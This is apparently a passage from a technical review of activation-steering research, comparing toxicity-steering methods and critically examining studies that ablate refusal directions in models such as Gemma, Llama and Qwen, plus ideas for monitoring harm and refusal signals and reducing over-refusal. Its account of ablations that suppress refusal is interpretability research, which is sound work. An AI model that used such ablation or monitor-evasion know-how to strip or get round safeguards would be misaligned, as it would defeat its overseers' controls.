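| Gemma | 0.5 | −1.6% (−5.0 to 1.9) | −0.1% (−0.6 to 0.4) |
| Gemma | 1 | −0.8% (−5.6 to 3.9) | −0.3% (−0.9 to 0.3) |
| Granite | 0.5 | 3.1% (−0.1 to 6.3) | −0.2% (−0.9 to 0.4) |
| Granite | 1 | 1.2% (−3.1 to 5.7) | 0.2% (−0.6 to 0.9) |

All eight intervals lie inside their margins. No correction for multiple tests is necessary, because the claim of equivalence required every test to succeed, so extra tests only made it harder to establish. The toxicity margin is also tight enough to be informative, because it is about half the 21% reduction that CHaRS had supposedly achieved relative to Linear-AcT on Gemma.

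At a single layer, the two methods were so similar that at strength 2 they produced identical continuations for 54% of the prompts on Gemma and 46% on Granite.

Makarov did not test Llama or Qwen, where the published gains were largest. He fitted each method only once, so the intervals reflect the choice of prompts but not the choice of comments used for fitting. His every-layer steering raised Gemma's perplexity on human-written text by 24 to 26% at full strength, compared with 1.5 to 7.2% in the published work. The published figures are for Wikipedia text, and the fitting comments come from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which may explain part of the gap.

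The equivalence between CHaRS and the difference of means also depends on clustering each text's mean activation. When Makarov kept the default settings but fitted on the last token of each comment, and steered one layer of Granite at strength 3, CHaRS left 34% less toxicity than the difference of means did.

### Thirty-two clusters of single tokens

Makarov then built a variant that could differ from the difference of means. It uses the sharp plan described earlier to pair 32 clusters of single tokens, and steers each token mainly according to its nearest clusters.

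At strength 1, the variant and the difference of means did not differ significantly in how much toxicity they left. At strength 2, the variant left 16% less than the difference of means on Gemma and 29% less on Granite. At strength 3, it left 37 to 39% less on Gemma and 51 to 61% less on Granite across three random seeds for k-means.

These percentages refer to what the difference of means leaves, which is already little. Counting the continuations that toxic-bert scored at 0.5 or more, out of 3,000, gives a better sense of the size of the gain:

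| | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | about 465 | about 615 |
| Difference of means, strength 3 | 50 | 128 |
| Token-level variant, strength 3 | 26 | 30 |

Most of the reduction comes from steering at all. The variant removes roughly half of the remainder on Gemma and three quarters on Granite.

The gain was robust to changes in the set-up. Makarov repeated the comparison at two other layers, with two other seeds, and on models with 8-bit and 4-bit weights. Of 28 such comparisons at strengths 2 and 3, 27 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception was an early layer of Gemma, where the variant had almost no advantage at strength 3.

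At equal strength, the variant reduces fluency more than the difference of means does, mostly on Granite, where its perplexity at strength 3 was 17% higher. But the difference of means has to be applied to Granite at a strength of about 4.4 to remove as much toxicity, and the variant's perplexity is then 12.5% lower. Makarov's percentages imply median perplexities on Granite of about 7 for the variant, and for the difference of means about 6 at the same strength and 8 at the same toxicity. On Gemma, the variant's perplexity at equal toxicity was 7.2% lower.

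Steering at strength 3 raises perplexity considerably with either method. On the milder prompts, where there is little toxicity to remove, the difference of means raised it by 23% on Gemma and 28% on Granite, and the variant raised it by 25% and 37%. The variant offers no advantage to someone who only needs gentle steering.

With the blurred plan instead of the sharp one, the models produced repeated fragments of text at strength 3. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell to 0.53 on Gemma and 0.63 on Granite, compared with about 0.9 for the difference of means. Much of this damage would not have shown up in the other measures. On Gemma, perplexity improved from 7.0 to 6.5 between strengths 2 and 3 even though the text got worse. On Granite at strength 2, the blurred plan left 36% less toxicity than the sharp one, but the text was already visibly damaged.

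### Where the classifiers disagree

The fitting comments and the training data of toxic-bert both come from Jigsaw, so the maps might learn to remove exactly what this classifier detects. The other classifiers therefore matter. This table shows how much less toxicity the variant left than the difference of means under each of them:

| Classifier | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
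|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic-bert | 16% | 39% | 29% | 61% |
| Offensive language | 3% | 9% | 7% | 18% |
| ToxiGen | 12% | 21% | 28% | 56% |

On Granite, the gain was significant at both strengths with all three classifiers. On Gemma, it was significant with the offensive-language classifier only at strength 3, and the differences with the ToxiGen classifier were in the same direction but not significant. Scoring the variant with JEV in the comparison at equal toxicity roughly halved its fluency advantage on both models.

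The percentage reductions for offensive language may be small partly because the classifier gives even harmless text a fairly high score, which leaves less room for a reduction. But the weak ToxiGen result on Gemma fits Makarov's finding that the clusters the map moves farthest contain mostly swear words, slurs and garbled strings. The variant may be better at removing crude words than at removing hostility expressed in polite language.

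The average also combines prompts where the variant did better than the difference of means with prompts where it did worse. At strength 2 on Gemma, the variant's toxicity was lower by more than 0.05 on 5.9% of the prompts and higher by more than 0.05 on 4.5%. On Granite, it was lower by that margin on 10.2% of the prompts and higher on 7.0%.

### A nearly constant push also helps

The results so far suggest that treating different tokens differently helps, but one of Makarov's controls casts doubt on this. It uses the same 32 clusters and the same pairing, but gives every cluster almost equal weight for every token, regardless of the cluster's size or distance. All tokens then receive almost the same push, with differences of less than 1% of its length, so the control is in effect a single vector.

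This vector gives every cluster's displacement equal weight, whereas the difference of means weights each displacement in proportion to the number of tokens in its cluster. Suppose 90% of toxic tokens are common words, with a displacement of length 1, and 10% are swear words, with a displacement of length 3 in the same direction. The difference of means has length 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, while the plain average has length 2 because the rare swear words count for more.

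Here is the change in toxicity, relative to the difference of means at the same strength:

| Strength | Gemma, token-level variant | Gemma, nearly constant map | Granite, token-level variant | Granite, nearly constant map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4% | −11% | −6% | −4% |
| 2 | −16% | −22% | −29% | −14% |
| 3 | −39% | −30% | −61% | −29% |

At strengths 2 and 3, the nearly constant map left 14 to 30% less toxicity than the difference of means, without distinguishing between tokens. Part of the reason is that its push along the difference of means is longer, by about 10% on Gemma and 4% on Granite. On Gemma, the map at strength 3 is therefore comparable to the difference of means at 3.3. Interpolating between Makarov's figures suggests that this alone would leave roughly 19% less toxicity, so the extra length could account for well over half of the 30% reduction. On Granite, the same estimate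 gives a reduction of only 5 to 8%, out of 29%. The rest presumably comes from the push's slightly different direction.

The token-level variant's push along the difference of means is about as long as that difference, so a harder push in this direction doesn't explain its gain. It pushes words typical of toxic comments 1 to 6% harder, and function words and punctuation 11 to 17% less. Each token also receives its own sideways push. Makarov did not test which of these parts reduces toxicity.

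In a direct comparison on Granite, the variant left clearly less toxicity than the nearly constant map. The gap was 15% of the toxicity left by the difference of means at strength 2, and 32% at strength 3. On Gemma the variant had no significant advantage in toxicity at any strength, though at strength 3 it was more fluent at equal toxicity. The Granite result supports treating tokens differently, but it is not conclusive, because the two maps differ both in how sharply they favour nearby clusters and in whether they weight clusters by occupancy. Either difference could explain the result.

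### The control that would decide it

Makarov did not test a single vector equal to the variant's average push, and he lists this among the missing controls. The test would replace the push on each token with the average push over many tokens. This would keep any improvement in the overall direction and remove only the differences between tokens. If the average vector worked as well as the variant, a better single direction would explain the gain, but if the variant still did better, the differences between tokens would matter.

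The comparison would have to be at equal toxicity, because sideways pushes that differ between tokens partly cancel in the average. The average vector would therefore be shorter than a typical push and would need a higher strength. The average should also be taken over the kind of text being steered, since the variant's average push was 17 to 22% away from the difference of means on the prompts but only 5 to 13% away on the fitting comments.

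Even if the variant performed better, the gain might come from varying the pushes, regardless of which tokens received them. To check, one could give each token the push that the variant computed for another token chosen at random. Testing whether optimal transport is necessary would take another control, such as pairing the same clusters at random while preserving their sizes.

A new set of prompts would make any of these tests more convincing. Makarov chose his settings partly from pilot runs on the same 3,000 prompts that he used for the results, so he may have somewhat overestimated the gains. He worked alone, with two models of about two billion parameters, and no human readers judged the text. He fixed the plan for the equivalence tests in his notes before running them but did not register it publicly. A second group could run the average-vector test without much computing power, because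 each of his configurations took about eight minutes on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

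## What clustering has shown about refusal

Refusal is the behaviour with the strongest evidence for a single direction, because researchers can switch it on and off in many models using one difference-of-means direction. If clustering shows that even refusal has several parts inside a model, other behaviours probably do too.

Piras and colleagues found that ablating several of their map's directions suppressed refusal more than ablating the difference of means in all eight models they tested. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the difference of means had no measurable effect. They conclude, mostly from geometric evidence, that refusal is a manifold, meaning a region of hidden-state space that several related directions span.

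### The geometry of the map's directions

In Llama-2-7B, the directions were strongly aligned with one another and with the difference of means. In Qwen2.5-3B, most cosine similarities were close to 1, while in Llama-3-8B a few were as low as 0.17. Piras and colleagues interpret the alignment as a sign that the directions express different aspects of one concept.

Each cluster direction is the difference between the harmful and harmless means plus the map unit's deviation from the harmful mean, so some alignment is inevitable. In Llama-2-7B, the two means were 8.82 apart, and harmful prompts were on average 5.85 from their own mean. Suppose every unit were as far from the harmful mean as a typical prompt, with deviations at right angles to the difference of means and to one another. The typical cosine between two directions would then be about 8.82² / (8.82² + 5.85²) ≈ 0.69. Units usually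 lie closer to the mean than individual prompts do, which makes the expected cosine higher. Strongly aligned directions would therefore appear even if the harmful prompts formed a single group with no separate clusters.

The ablation reduced the spread of the harmful prompts from 5.85 to 1.25 and the distance between the two means from 8.82 to 2.18. Piras and colleagues take this to mean that ablation removes the dimensions in which harmful prompts vary and makes the prompts resemble harmless ones.

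Part of this follows from arithmetic, because ablation is a projection, which can bring two points closer together but can't move them apart. In an invented example, each hidden state has three coordinates, representing topic, harm and wording in that order. Four harmful prompts have the hidden states (4, 2, 1), (4, 2, −1), (−4, 2, 1) and (−4, 2, −1), and the harmless mean is (0, 0, 0). Two clusters, one for each topic, give the directions (4, 2, 0) and (−4, 2, 0).

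| Directions removed | Spread of harmful prompts | Distance between means |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 2 |
| Difference of means | 4.12 | 0 |
| Both cluster directions | 1 | 0 |

Removing both cluster directions reduces the spread by three quarters even if topic has nothing to do with refusal, so a smaller spread is not good evidence that refusal has been suppressed. The distance between the means is no better as evidence. Projecting out the difference of means reduces this distance to zero, yet ablating that direction had no measurable effect on refusal in Llama-2-7B. Removing a single direction with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the difference of means would be enough to reduce the distance from 8.82 to 2.18.

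The arithmetic of projection may not explain all of the change. Piras and colleagues ablated the directions at every layer, so each layer also worked on altered inputs. One could separate the two effects by applying the same projections to the original hidden states, without rerunning the model, and comparing the results, but they don't report doing this.

They also found that models refused less as the harmful prompts became less spread out, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.98. But each correlation was calculated from only seven points from one model, and both quantities tend to change as more directions are removed. At one stage in Llama-2-7B, the spread rose from 3.07 to 3.17 while refusals continued to fall.

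### How much the map contributed

Piras and colleagues selected their directions for their effect on refusal, but the difference of means gave them only one candidate. For each model, they also tried ablating different numbers of directions and reported the best result as their main one, apparently choosing it by performance on the test prompts. The comparison favoured the difference of means in one respect, because they used the layer where ablating it worked best. They could not reproduce the partial effect that Arditi and colleagues had reported for the difference of means in Llama-2-7B, so one of their sharpest contrasts is less certain.

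The advantage could therefore come from the map, the selection, or removing more dimensions. No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared by October 2026.

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) offers indirect evidence from a comparison of several ways to find refusal directions in Qwen models. Ablating random directions did not reduce refusal, except in the smallest model. One method used text embeddings to group harmful prompts by topic, then computed a difference of means for each topic. When several directions were ablated, this method generally worked about as well as one that trains directions specifically to control refusal, and much better in one model.

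Winninger's study suggests that a simple grouping by topic can produce useful directions. It did not test a self-organising map, so it can't show whether one would do better. It does make a successful ablation weaker evidence that the clusters correspond to natural parts of refusal.

### Cones and independent directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal has several distinct mechanisms. They searched for directions using gradients rather than by clustering hidden states. Gradients measure how small changes to a vector affect the model's output.

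They also looked for concept cones. A cone consists of all the vectors

λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ

where b₁ to bₖ are perpendicular unit vectors and none of the numbers λ₁ to λₖ is negative. In two dimensions, it is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. Every vector in a refusal cone should strengthen refusal when added and weaken it when ablated.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* tested each cone by drawing 256 vectors from it and measuring the effect of ablating them. This sampling gives stronger evidence than a few successful directions because it covers many mixtures of them. The paper found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models it tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

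Steering alone can't show that refusal depends on a five-dimensional cone, because a single direction could give the same result. If refusal depended only on a direction g, we could still choose five perpendicular unit vectors that each have a cosine similarity of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with g. Every vector in their cone would then have a cosine similarity of at least 0.45 with g, so adding any of them would strengthen refusal.

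Ablation is a stricter test, but it can also mislead. Suppose a harmful prompt has the hidden state g + 2s, where s is a perpendicular unit vector that does not affect refusal. The direction g + 2s also has a cosine of 0.45 with g, but ablating it removes the entire state, including the component along g. Training that rewards a strong effect can find directions like this, much as in the subspace illusion.

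This is why Wollschläger and colleagues' second idea, representational independence, is important. They show that intervening on one of two perpendicular directions can still affect the other. Suppose a hidden state is (3, 1), and the next layer adds the first number to the second whenever the first is positive. The second number normally becomes 4. Ablating the first direction sets the first number to 0, so the second stays at 1.

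Representational independence takes both linear and nonlinear effects of this kind into account. Wollschläger and colleagues report several refusal directions that pass this stricter test, and conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. If the result holds up, it is better evidence for separate mechanisms than low cosine similarity between directions.

Winninger's results fit less well with a cone in which every direction controls refusal. His method finds the directions that a classifier of harmful and harmless prompts is most sensitive to. In Qwen3-8B, steering along the first direction made the model refuse harmless requests. Steering along the second caused some refusals but soon produced nonsense, and the other three had little or no effect. Ablation was also much less effective when it left out the first direction. These results look more like one main direction with several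 supporting ones, although Winninger says that a mistake in his implementation could explain the weak steering.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

The cosines between Joad and colleagues' eleven directions are typically 0.4 to 0.6, but in Gemma-2-9B they range from −0.06 to 0.92. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar items, separated the seven directions for safety and content policy from the four for requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person. The published cosines average 0.71 within the safety group, 0.64 within the other group and 0.42 between the two groups.

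For the ten directions that share a pool of harmless prompts, the average cosine between the groups is 0.47. A shared starting point alone could give a cosine of 0.5, as with the steering vectors between languages, so the moderate cosines between the groups aren't evidence of a shared refusal component.

Although steering along any of the directions increased both refusal and over-refusal, the directions did differ at moderate strengths, as these ranges for Gemma show:

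| Directions | Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content policy | 30 | 95–99% | 56–82% |
| Other four | 30 | 91–96% | 38–40% |
| Safety and content policy | 60 | 99–100% | 96–100% |
| Other four | 60 | 94–100% | 47–71% |

At equal strength, the safety directions caused far more over-refusal than the other four directions. But the other four at strength 60 gave results similar to the safety directions at strength 30, so the two groups seem to offer roughly the same trade-off at different strengths. Refusal of harmful requests was also so close to 100% that the test can't detect small differences in selectivity.

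At strength 10, the weakest setting, Gemma refused 20 to 29% of the harmless requests, although the test set was designed so that it would refuse half of them without steering. Steering towards refusal would not normally halve this rate, so these figures may come from a different set of prompts.

The manner of refusal varied more clearly, at least in Gemma. When the researchers steered with the three directions for anthropomorphic, indeterminate and unsupported requests, 92 to 100% of Gemma's responses to harmful requests cited the model's own limitations. In Llama, none of these directions made such refusals the most common kind. The claim that the directions affect how a model refuses, rather than whether it refuses, is therefore well supported in Gemma but less so in other models.

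After Joad and colleagues ablated a safety direction, Gemma still refused 34 to 45% of non-safety requests, Llama 11 to 49% and Qwen 15 to 47%, depending on the category. They had selected these requests because Gemma refused them, so the figures for Llama and Qwen don't show how much the ablation changed those models.

Some refusals may survive because the estimated direction was poor, not because they use a separate mechanism, since a different safety direction hardly reduced refusals of any kind in Gemma. Joad and colleagues also argue for a shared component because a direction mixed from all eleven categories affected refusals broadly. They report success rates of 70 to 87% for this direction in their main table, but their detailed results for such mixtures average only 27 to 46%. The higher figures match those for directions built in other ways, and for Qwen the matching direction came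 from a single dataset.

### Shared latents

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for shared features behind the different directions. For each category, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 latents by how much more often each was active when the model refused a harmful request than when it answered a harmless one. They then compared the top 1,000 latents from each category.

The paper reports that between 878 and 893 latents appear in all eleven lists, depending on the layer. These counts are too high. A latent in all eleven lists must also be in both lists of every pair, and the paper's own tables show that some pairs share only 787, 767 and 731 latents at the three layers studied.

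Even 731 is far more than the 61 latents that two random lists would share on average. But few latents are active at any one token, so a category may have fewer than 1,000 latents that distinguish refusals from answers. The rest of its list would be latents with tied scores, and lists could overlap because the software broke ties in the same order. Counting only latents with clearly positive scores would avoid this problem.

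A more informative test used just ten latents per category. In Gemma, adding the average of their directions increased both refusal and over-refusal, while adding random latents had much weaker effects. The pattern was less regular in Llama. With the average direction for crime-related requests added, it refused 98% of harmless requests but only 59% of harmful ones.

A shared latent also may not represent a single concept. GPT-4 labelled latents using the prompts that activated them most. It gave latent 550 a label about harmful public messages when the prompts came from the combined data, but one about unsupported media when they came from the data on the model's abilities. The labels partly reflect which examples GPT-4 saw, but they are a reason not to treat every shared latent as a general refusal feature.

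### One direction or many

Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the same space. Piras and colleagues criticise the cone approach for requiring perpendicular directions, because their own directions are aligned. But any set of aligned directions has the same span as some perpendicular set, and removing that span completely has the same effect whichever set is used to describe it. A cone also contains many aligned vectors. Two directions drawn uniformly at random from a five-dimensional cone have an average cosine of 0.70. The map's directions could therefore lie inside a refusal cone.

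Their direct comparison is also inconclusive, because they removed several map directions together but only one gradient-trained direction. The number of directions therefore differed as well as the method.

Joad and colleagues' uniform steering results are also compatible with several mechanisms. Suppose a model's hidden state has two numbers, where the first represents harm and the second represents missing information, and the model refuses whenever they add up to at least 1.

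| Request | Hidden state | Total | Total after adding 1 to either number | Total after ablating the first number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Incomplete | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Steering along either direction makes this model refuse everything. Ablating the first direction stops it from refusing the harmful request, but it still refuses the incomplete one. A model can thus represent several reasons for refusing and combine them into one decision, which would explain why refusal looks simpler under steering than under ablation.

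Studies disagree on whether one direction accounts for most refusals of harmful requests. Joad and colleagues found that one well-chosen safety direction did, while Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent mechanisms. Differences between models may explain part of the disagreement. In Winninger's study, one direction suppressed refusal much less in the two largest Qwen3 models than in the smaller ones. He suggests that larger models use more dimensions, but the trend comes from four models in one family.

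The studies also define success differently. Joad and colleagues count whether the model refused, whereas Piras and colleagues count whether it gave a harmful answer that complied with the request. A response that agrees to help but is useless counts as a success only by the first measure. Winninger used two language models as judges, and they agreed on 84% of responses. To compare the accounts fairly, researchers would need to run all the methods on the same models and report refusal, harmful compliance and incoherent text separately.

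### Monitoring refusal

A monitor that uses only the difference of means may miss rare kinds of harmful request, since large clusters dominate the mean. Adding cluster directions could help, but they have to be tested as detectors, because a direction that steers the model well may not detect harmful requests well.

It also makes sense to monitor harm and refusal separately, because the usual refusal direction largely represents harm, as the earlier comparison of refused and answered prompts showed. Winninger cites a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, which found that when a prompt gets past a model's safeguards, the model can still represent the request as harmful while its refusal signal is suppressed. A high harm signal with a low refusal signal would therefore be a useful warning, which a single combined score could hide.

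Which token a monitor reads matters too. According to another study that Winninger cites, some reasoning models detect harmful intent early in their reasoning but trigger a refusal only near the end. A monitor that reads only the last token of the prompt could miss this.

Tests also need varied prompts, because a monitor that does well on one narrow benchmark may be less accurate on others. Winninger's linear probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with over 95% accuracy on a mostly English dataset dominated by cybersecurity, but did much worse on matched pairs in four languages. Errors in the machine-written pairs and translations may account for part of the drop.

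### Reducing over-refusal

Steering a model away from refusal can reduce over-refusal, but it can also make the model answer harmful requests. In Joad and colleagues' experiments, ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmless requests but also removed most refusals on safety grounds.

A more promising starting point is the over-refusal direction, the difference between refused and answered harmless requests. As noted earlier, its cosine with the main refusal direction is very low. Estimates from separate halves of the data had an average cosine with each other of 0.77 for the over-refusal direction and 0.92 for the main one, so noise doesn't explain the low value.

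The direction that Joad and colleagues call OverRefusal is different from this one and seems to come from a different contrast. They describe the category as harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, but according to their appendix, they built it from XSTest's unsafe prompts and harmless lookalikes. That would explain why the OverRefusal direction has a cosine of 0.72 with the direction for requests about crime. Its effects therefore can't show the effect of steering against over-refusal itself.

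The low cosine doesn't guarantee a safe intervention, because perpendicular directions can still interact in later layers. Researchers would have to steer against the over-refusal direction and check that the model still refuses harmful requests, including kinds not used to compute the direction. Clustering the wrongly refused prompts could show whether they need more than one direction, although a small sample may not give several reliable centres.

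Changing the training data is an alternative to steering. Joad and colleagues cite Kim and Kim (2026), who trained models on the reasons for a refusal instead of stock refusal phrases. The models refused fewer harmless requests and remained safe on harmful ones.
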